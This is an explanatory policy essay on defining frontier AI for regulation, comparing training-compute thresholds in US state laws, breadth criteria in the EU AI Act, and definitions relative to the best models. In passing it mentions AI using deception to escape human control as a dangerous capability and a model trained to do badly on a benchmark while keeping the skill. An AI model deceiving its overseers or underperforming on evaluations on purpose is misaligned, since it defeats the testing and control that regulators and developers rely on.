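# Defining Frontier AI by Capability: Breadth of Tasks and Severe-Harm Relevance Alongside Compute

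## What a definition of frontier AI is for and what it can be built from

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments and AI companies give these models extra scrutiny because they can do a very wide range of things, some of them possibly dangerous, and because even their developers cannot fully predict what the next one will be able to do. People disagree about how laws should define which models belong to the group. Most laws so far use the amount of computation that went into training a model. Critics want laws to use what the model can do, either instead of computation or alongside it.

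The set of models considered frontier changes fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, gave eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, none of which were among the earlier eight.

A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is a model plus whatever people build around it. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) describes one such addition, a scaffold, which is a program that prompts a model to make a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser and has it carry out the plan step by step. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent, and a better scaffold can make the agent more capable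 without changing the model. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many different tasks. A narrow model, by contrast, does one task or a few. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Why a law needs a line

If a legislature requires the makers of frontier models to test them for dangerous abilities, report accidents and admit outside auditors, the definition of "frontier model" determines which companies bear the cost of complying. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when the term is left vague: cautious companies spend money on duties they do not have, others break the rule without meaning to, and lawyers argue about its scope in court.

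A definition of frontier AI is over-inclusive if it covers models that give no cause for regulation, and under-inclusive if it misses models that do. A rule based on headcount makes both errors. A law covering every AI developer with more than a thousand employees would include a supermarket chain trying out a small model of its own, but miss a laboratory of a few hundred people that trains one of the strongest models in the world. Bommasani and colleagues advise against such rules for these reasons, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with very influential models.

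A definition that guards against missing strong models tends to catch unremarkable ones, and vice versa. Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, show this. Both relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model of that size did in 2024. The performance criterion protected against missing strong models that had become cheap to make. The final version dropped it and required a newly trained model both to exceed the compute figure and to cost more than $100 million to train. The added cost requirement protected against catching unremarkable models once computing became cheap.

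### Who is in scope, and what they must then do

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity comes under more scrutiny. AI policy uses such rules to decide who is regulated at all, and what a regulated developer must do about a particular model, which may mean releasing it freely, adding safeguards or holding it back.

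*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes both kinds of line. A developer should be able to tell before training whether a planned model will count as frontier AI, and if it will, the developer must assess its risks. The results then determine whether and how the developer deploys the model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led international group, also separates the two. Its definition of frontier AI contains no fixed number, but for risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before deployment.

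A threshold that decides which models are in scope has to be inexpensive to check and usable early, because every developer must check it, including the many whose models will turn out to be harmless. It can be crude if a false alarm leads only to a round of testing. A threshold that sets developers' duties must be accurate, but checking it can be slow and expensive because few developers ever face it.

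Much of the disagreement over whether to define frontier AI by compute or by capability comes from confusing the decision about which models to test with the decision about what restrictions to impose. Compute predicts risk poorly, which is a serious objection to a rule that forbids release above 10^26 FLOP but a much weaker one to a rule that only requires a test above that figure. Bommasani and colleagues consider compute a poor measure of risk but still accept that it may work as a first filter. Likewise, nobody can test a model before it exists, which is a strong objection to using dangerous abilities to decide which models a rule first covers, but hardly an objection to using them to decide on safeguards later.

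The separation is imperfect. Some duties, such as securing a model against theft during training, begin on entry, so a false alarm can impose a greater burden than testing alone. Testing can also correct a crude filter's mistake of including a harmless model, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested.

### Five tests for a criterion

Almost every proposed criterion is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule is meant to address. Lawmakers care about harm, but nobody can measure a model's future harm directly. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A criterion should therefore be judged first by how well it tracks risk. Bommasani and colleagues would have lawmakers start from the rule's purpose. They would test models for a particular skill if the aim is to prevent its misuse, and look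 at revenue or headcount if the aim is to spare start-ups.

A definition of frontier AI also needs to use properties that can be measured. Engineers have fairly settled methods for counting FLOP, but ability is harder to measure. It is usually measured with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks or questions on which each model gets a score, and benchmarks that capture the many abilities of a general-purpose model are notoriously difficult to build. Ideally, an outsider could repeat the measurement too. An outside evaluator with access to the model can rerun an ability test, but checking a developer's compute figure may require access to records of the machines it used.

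Criteria also differ in when they can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, since the training run has to be budgeted, but it gets test results after training and learns the number of users only after release. This limits the duties that a criterion can support. For example, a rule about the choice of training data is of little use if a developer finds out after release that the rule applied.

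A fourth test is resistance to gaming. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer might train a model to just below the threshold or, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, openly release a model below the threshold that someone else then trains past it. Companies can evade a rule more crudely when they judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York to warn that such rules can result in almost no visible compliance.

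Finally, a criterion should remain useful as technology changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that number, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and the measure itself eventually became obsolete. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this left the controls ineffective at best for several years. Compute thresholds for AI can become too low in the same way, but they can also become too high as algorithms improve. The UK government's discussion paper cites research in which better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. If that rate held for five years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 3 × 10^24, one thirty-second as much, and a fixed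 threshold would miss the new model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that falls by formula as newer models do better on benchmarks, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

These tests conflict because a criterion closer to actual harm is usually harder to measure, and its result comes later. Anderljung and colleagues reviewed the options for a legal definition and found none fully satisfying.

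### The wordings of 2023 and 2024

There are two kinds of early definition. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from universities, think tanks and AI companies, used "frontier AI" for very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that would put public safety at severe risk. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power and using deception to escape human control.

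The word "could" matters because the group thought that no model then in use had reached this level, and that nobody could reliably say which one would be first. It therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might reach it. The group also excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons and found over 40,000 candidate molecules. But the group thought more targeted laws were better suited to such cases, because people who build a tool for that purpose intend or at least foresee the harm. A foundation model that somebody could fine-tune for the same work would still count as frontier AI.

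Three months later, the UK government published a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models "that can perform a wide variety of tasks" and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It excluded AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 because each does too few things. The definition does not mention danger, although danger was the reason for the summit. The government hoped that general ability would indicate which models were dangerous. Its introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) used the same definition but let some narrow AI with dangerous abilities into the discussions, reasoning that nobody could know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be".

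In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reported that leading developers would publish frameworks on how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. The commitments' definition of frontier AI keeps the British wording of October 2023 with two small changes. It covers "models or systems", so an agent can qualify as well as the model inside it. It also drops the word "today's". Read literally, "today's most advanced models" in a paper of October 2023 sets the bar at the level of that autumn, which a great many models would clear by now. Without "today's", the bar rises as the leading models improve, so a model that stays the same eventually stops qualifying.

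Neither version specifies how close a model must be to the most advanced one. If "matches" is read strictly, only the leading model qualifies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, had set a looser standard. In the passage that Anderljung and colleagues quote, a model need only be close to the average of the most capable existing models, but it must also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities.

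### The building blocks

These wordings are built from a few reusable parts. All of them include breadth, but in slightly different senses. "Foundation model" refers to broad training and adaptability, while "a wide variety of tasks" refers to what the finished model does. Severe-harm capability, meaning an ability that could materially help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, is central to the first family. The British and Seoul texts omit it and instead use how a model compares with the best models.

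The weakest point of a purely relative definition seems to be that a model can stop counting as frontier AI while remaining just as dangerous. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, for example, may lose the label when a better model comes out. Anderljung and colleagues saw this problem, and expected that once regulators had identified dangerous models, they could also cover training runs likely to reproduce the same abilities behind the frontier. They also considered comparing new models with the most capable model already shown to *lack* dangerous abilities. Regulators would then look only at models more capable than that one, and the range of models to watch would shrink as they learned more. But it is hard to tell beforehand whether a planned model will be more capable, since one with less compute may have a better algorithm.

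None of the early definitions uses inputs such as compute or cost as a condition. Anderljung and colleagues do suggest a compute figure, for example 10^26 FLOP, as an initial way to find candidates, and the statutes now in force resemble this suggestion rather than their definition. A definition could also include the size of the developer, but none of those here does.

Later definitions have recombined these elements. The Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* (2023) combines the two families, requiring breadth, parity with the best models and possible severe danger. Under the World Internet Conference's broader definition, a leading model in a specialised domain can qualify, as can agents and robots built on frontier models.

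| Wording | Input (compute, cost) | Breadth | Severe-harm capability | Standing relative to the best models | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | No; suggested as a first way to find candidates | Yes, through "foundation models" | Yes, if the model *could* have it | No; suggested as a way to find candidates | No |
| UK government discussion paper, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes, against "today's" models | No |
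| *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* | No | Yes | No | Yes, with no date attached | No |
| Gradient Institute, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, if the model *could* have it | Yes | No |
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Mentioned as typical, with no threshold | Typical but not required | Only as "major risks" in general | Yes, in general or specialised domains | No |

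## The case for defining frontier AI by training compute

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this kind of rule in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators need an easy way to pick out the few models worth examining, and that compute is currently "the most suitable metric" for doing so, though they do not claim that it measures danger.

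### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

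Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold in the state laws.

Someone who does not know these figures can calculate training compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler's example is one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Chips run slower than that in real training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by a research group that tracks AI training, assumes that they reach 20 to 60% of their top speed. By its figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 of the newer H100 chips 100 days at 40% of top speed.

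There is no standard method for counting training compute yet. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter, because the compute used to train leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth. But an error of that size could put a model measured at 9 × 10^25 operations on the wrong side of a 10^26 threshold.

### Why regulators like the number

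The most important and most disputed argument for using compute is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls steadily as training compute grows. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can also do more harm, because people can misuse them for more things and more people rely on them.

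Heim and Koessler admit that each of these relationships is only approximate. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability seems to appear all at once, and on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a time. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society defends itself. They call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They are also unsure whether it works at all for specialised biology models, where scaling laws are poorly established and data quality matters much more. Such models need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would apply to many developers.

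Defining frontier AI by training compute is practical because a company can estimate compute before training starts. The company then knows in advance whether a rule will apply, and can protect the model against theft from the first day of training.

Compute is also fairly hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the skill it is meant to measure. Cutting compute, however, makes the model itself worse if the design and training method stay the same, which is an important condition.

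Outsiders can also check compute, in principle. Companies that rent out data centres can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking is harder without such records. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. To find candidates, it looked for models that scored as well on benchmarks as models known to be above that figure. Epoch AI was using capability as a proxy for compute, which is the reverse of what the laws do.

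Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more money. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. A threshold at that level excludes most universities and start-ups.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The act also requires a foundation model to be broad but gives no way to measure breadth, so in practice the compute threshold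 determines which models qualify as frontier models.

The law requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments.

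New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor on computing costs and covered models distilled from larger ones, but amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and adopts the same revenue tier. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

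Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same compute threshold and revenue tier. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027. From January 2028 they must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' definitions "materially identical" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

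### How the proxy weakens

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given performance, but nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI reports estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, three years ago. Matching a 10^26 FLOP model of that time would now take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow rate and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast rate. The second figure is far below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

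Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. They also doubt that a threshold must fall as fast as efficiency rises, because society may become better at coping with a given level of ability. One possible fix is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the method. If a developer's methods were five times as efficient as those of 2023, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^26. But somebody would have to choose a performance measure for comparing methods, and would need confidential details from the developer to calculate effective compute. Heim and Koessler sensibly recommend against using it in regulation for now, since it gives up most of what made compute attractive.

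Distillation is a quicker way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, typically on answers the large one generates. The small model picks up much of the large one's behaviour for a fraction of the compute. The definitions in the three state laws count the compute used for a model's own training and later modifications, but do not mention the compute that went into the model it imitates. The preamble to the EU AI Act is a little broader because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

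How much this matters depends on who distils the model. If one company makes both models, the larger one already brings the company under the law, though the smaller one may not need its own report. A competitor that trains its own model on the larger model's answers could fall outside the law altogether. New York's original act addressed distilled models directly, and it seems a pity that harmonising the states' laws meant dropping that provision.

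A developer can also build on a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate models while they run, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier ability below a training threshold. Three of these involve reuse: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, taking components from existing models, and expanding an existing model.

The state laws cover some of this. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model meets the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Read literally, this definition excludes a company that downloads someone else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and retrains it using little compute, even if the retraining removes the safeguards. Illinois's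 wording is shorter and less clear on this point.

Heim and Koessler would count even less compute than the states do. They recommend measuring only pre-training, the large initial run, because scaling laws describe the effect of that run and because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute. The most it added in any case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their fine-tuning figures are from 2024, and developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so the states' broader count looks like the better choice today.

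The last gap arises without extra training. A model can use more computation when it answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses this extra computation. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction presumably varies a lot from task to task. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much computation its user devotes to an answer, which no training figure can reflect. Ansari finds that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order, since revoked, covers this kind of computation. The definitions in the three state laws do not count it either.

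### How many models will cross the line

Growing training budgets push more models over the compute threshold, even as better methods let strong models stay under it. In May 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of how many models will exceed the threshold. Epoch first projects each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models will be spread out below the largest much as they were between 2010 and 2024, when a few were near the top and many were far below. After adjusting for how many models will stay close to the leader, Epoch draws the expected number of new models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

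xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. The median scenario has the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of new models growing by 18% a year.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

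In the conservative scenario, spending levels off once companies finish the data centres already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors put about $1 trillion into a single computing cluster by 2030.

These counts include only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time, so the true totals will be higher. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, whereas a regulator might count two. In a second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the Centre for the Governance of AI projects between 103 and 306 models above the lower figure of 10^25 by the end of 2028. This forecast also uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not really independent confirmation. The Center for Data Innovation was still relying on Epoch AI's projection in August 2026, when it complained that a threshold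 meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred.

The complaint is fair, but it applies less to the state laws than the totals suggest. The states regulate developers, and a large developer writes one framework for all its frontier models. Epoch AI did not forecast how many developers there will be. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less are also exempt from the heavier duties, however many models they train.

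### What a first filter can do

Heim and Koessler reply to most of these objections that compute should only be a first filter, with test results deciding which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The threshold helps the regulator decide where to look, though crossing it does not make a platform harmful. The state laws similarly use compute to determine which companies they cover, then require large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

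This is a good answer to the objection that compute is a weak indicator of danger, since a false alarm mostly means some tests and paperwork for the developer. Lawmakers can also raise the threshold to keep the growing number of models manageable. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators review it at least every couple of months, or tie it to the largest current model, for example at a tenth of that model's compute.

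In practice, lawmaking is slower. An early version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to address opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes once a year, and the legislature can choose whether to act on them. Agencies in New York and Illinois will start publishing recommended updates in 2028 and 2029.

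Even a regulator that updated the compute threshold quickly would face a dilemma, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same capability now takes less compute. But the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so ever smaller companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. A separate revenue tier eases the conflict, because regulators can then lower the threshold without putting the heaviest duties on start-ups. However, a small company with a very strong model also escapes those duties. California's legislature knowingly accepted this gap, acknowledging in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that another law may then be necessary.

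Using the compute threshold as a filter does not help with dangerous models that fall below it, and lowering the threshold is a poor remedy. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP might cover more distilled models and more models that reason at length, but it would also cover many ordinary ones. In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP.

Better drafting could close some of the gaps. A law could cover any model distilled from a covered one, as New York's first version did, or specify when someone who modifies a covered model takes on its developer's duties. The compute a model uses to answer questions is harder to address, because the amount can change with every question while the model stays the same. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" and add separate rules for monitoring models in use. Even Erben and colleagues, whose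 defence of the EU's threshold Ansari considers the most technically detailed, treat enforcement once models are in use as an open problem.

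## The case for defining frontier AI by breadth of tasks

Training compute describes how a developer made a model. Supporters of a breadth criterion assess the range of distinct tasks the finished model can perform competently. EU law calls this property generality and uses it to define a legal category. Other definitions combine breadth with a comparison to the best models of the day.

### Why breadth might matter in itself

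Product law often sets rules for a product based on the purpose its maker states. The European Commission took this approach when it proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who traced how several AI laws arrived at their definitions, describe how lawmakers then had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a framework for narrowly defined uses after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

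The AI Act's framework suits narrow tools well. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding on loans and assisting in robotic surgery. A company that sells an exam scorer knows how it will be used, but the developer of a chatbot does not know that a teacher will use it to grade pupils, an example that Lenhart and colleagues take from Boine and Rolnick. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school then takes on a provider's legal duties. The developer could try to foresee every such use and tune a separate model for each, but those models would no longer be general-purpose.

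Breadth also matters because skills combine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that models which generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A model that can read chemistry papers, write code and plan a series of steps can do work that requires all three. With a separate tool for each skill, a person would have to understand each result and carry it to the next tool. Rules written for each tool would not cover what the combined skills make possible.

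A broad model can also spread a single flaw to many products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the leading developers, partly because frontier AI is entering many critical sectors at once. By contrast, cars, aircraft and food each stay within their own domain, often with stricter outside inspection. If a model tends to write insecure code, software companies, banks and hospitals that build on it may all inherit the weakness, and the developer's fix can help all of them. This is a good reason to regulate the model as well as the products, but only a partial reason to use breadth as the criterion, because the damage also depends on how many people build on the model.

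In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) criticise the EU's AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye. The comparison is a little unfair, since a product built on a general model can also fall under the Act's high-risk rules. But many of the duties then apply to the product's builder, who may know much less about the model than its developer does.

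### Breadth in the EU AI Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data instead of relying on human-added labels, only as an example, so a broad model trained another way would still count.

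Three recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, expand on this. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre on turning the definition into tests, set them out:

- Recital 97 bases the definition on what a model can do, above all its generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently.
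- Recital 98 allows the number of parameters to serve as a sign of generality. A model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general.
- Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

A billion parameters is a low threshold, since Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has about four hundred times as many. The EU's category therefore extends well beyond frontier models, and its duties are fairly light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties suit the reasons for caring about breadth, because a company that builds a product on somebody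 else's model needs to know what the model can and cannot do, whether or not it is dangerous. The Act reserves its safety duties for a smaller group of models with "systemic risk".

Article 3(63) does not say how to measure any of its important terms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show how hard it is to define a "use" with the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. One could call its use "social media", "translation" or just "predicting the next word", and the model looks less general with each description. The Act also does not explain how well a model must do a task to do it "competently".

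### How the Commission fell back on compute

In July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on who must comply. It thought it unfeasible to list the tasks a model must be able to perform to qualify, and it wanted a criterion that was simple to check, since many companies have to find out whether the rules apply to them. It therefore decided that a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

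The compute figure comes from Recital 98. The Commission asked how much compute developers typically use to train a model of about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the models behind the draft figure only for research, and it considered these unrepresentative of the models it wanted to cover.

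The conversion from parameters to compute is rough. The Commission's own data cover eight widely used, unnamed models that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. One has 3.8 billion parameters, well over the recital's one billion, but took less than the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

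The Commission also gives hypothetical examples, most of them models that used ten times the threshold and still fall outside the category.

| Hypothetical model | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the indicator? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Model that transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it does little else |
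| Model that sharpens images | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it does little else |
| Model that makes music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it does little else |
| Sound-effects model whose speech soon stops making sense | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it does little else |
| Model for chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Model of the weather or of physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
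| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |

The examples show that compute matters little in judging breadth. All but one of these models used the same amount of compute, and the Commission separates them by what they produce and how many things they do well. The type of output is a crude measure of breadth, but it is enough to exclude the chess and weather models. For the others, the Commission assumes that the model is narrow and does not explain how a provider would show this. The image sharpener starts from a picture rather than text, so on a strict reading it should not meet the indicator.

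Under the guidelines, a model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it is unusually broad, but none of the examples illustrates this. This exception may become the more important one as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

EU lawmakers made breadth the legal test and suggested parameter count as a sign of it. They left the European Commission to replace parameter count with compute, which the Commission calls "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds for models with systemic risk should be "strong predictors of generality", which is much more than the Commission claims for compute.

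Breadth still overrides the EU's compute indicator when a model above the threshold turns out to be narrow or one below it turns out to be broad. Under California's law, by contrast, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, however much it can do. The EU guidelines are also not binding. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, and it would have to interpret the wording of Article 3(63), including "competently", which Lenhart and colleagues criticise the Commission for not explaining.

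The European Commission appears not to have revised its guidelines so far, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still showed the July 2025 text in April 2026. The regulation that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mistakes about scope have become more expensive because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said that it may in future consider benchmarks when deciding which models are general-purpose.

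### Comparing a model with the best of its time

Breadth alone is not enough to define frontier AI. Hundreds of models are probably above the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and few people would call all of them frontier AI. One solution is to require breadth and then compare each broad model with the strongest ones.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on the safety of their most advanced models. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", as measured by ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

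Brundage and colleagues similarly define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. They prefer to define it by capabilities rather than by compute or spending because capabilities are more directly related to risk. They concentrate on the leading models because people understand the newest abilities least.

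The two rules usually produce the same result. Suppose model A is the best in the world when it is released in January 2025, and a better model, B, is widely available from June 2025. Under the Forum's rule, A remains a frontier model until June 2026, when B has been widely available for 12 months. Under the other rule, A also stops being a frontier model in June 2026, because it is then more than a year behind.

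The two definitions differ in some less ordinary cases. Brundage and colleagues count systems, so adding good tools to an older model could bring the combination back to the frontier. The Forum counts only models and compares them only with models in wide use, so a very strong model that its developer uses only internally would not raise the threshold for other models. The Forum's wording also seems to include a general-purpose model that is ahead only in high-risk abilities, even if its scores on ordinary benchmarks are mediocre.

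Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the gap in time can have the strange effect of leaving very few frontier systems when progress slows. If the best score on some index rises by 12 points a year, a model can trail the leader by 12 points and still count as frontier AI, but if progress slows to 3 points a year, it can trail by only 3. The effect might not last, because in a long standstill other developers would catch up with the leader and no model would become a year out of date.

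A relative rule is also awkward for the companies it covers, because a developer can estimate its own training compute but cannot know what its competitors will release next. Brundage and colleagues accept that cruder measures are often more predictable and easier to administer. They offer their definition mainly for research and policy discussion, and want any legal version to be easy to change.

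### When a model leaves the category without changing

Open-weight models are the hardest cases for a relative definition. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Such a model may already trail the best closed models when it is released. If it trails by four months, a one-year rule covers it for another eight, provided the leaders keep improving. If it trails by thirteen months, the rule never covers it. Downloaded copies remain just as capable after the model leaves the category.

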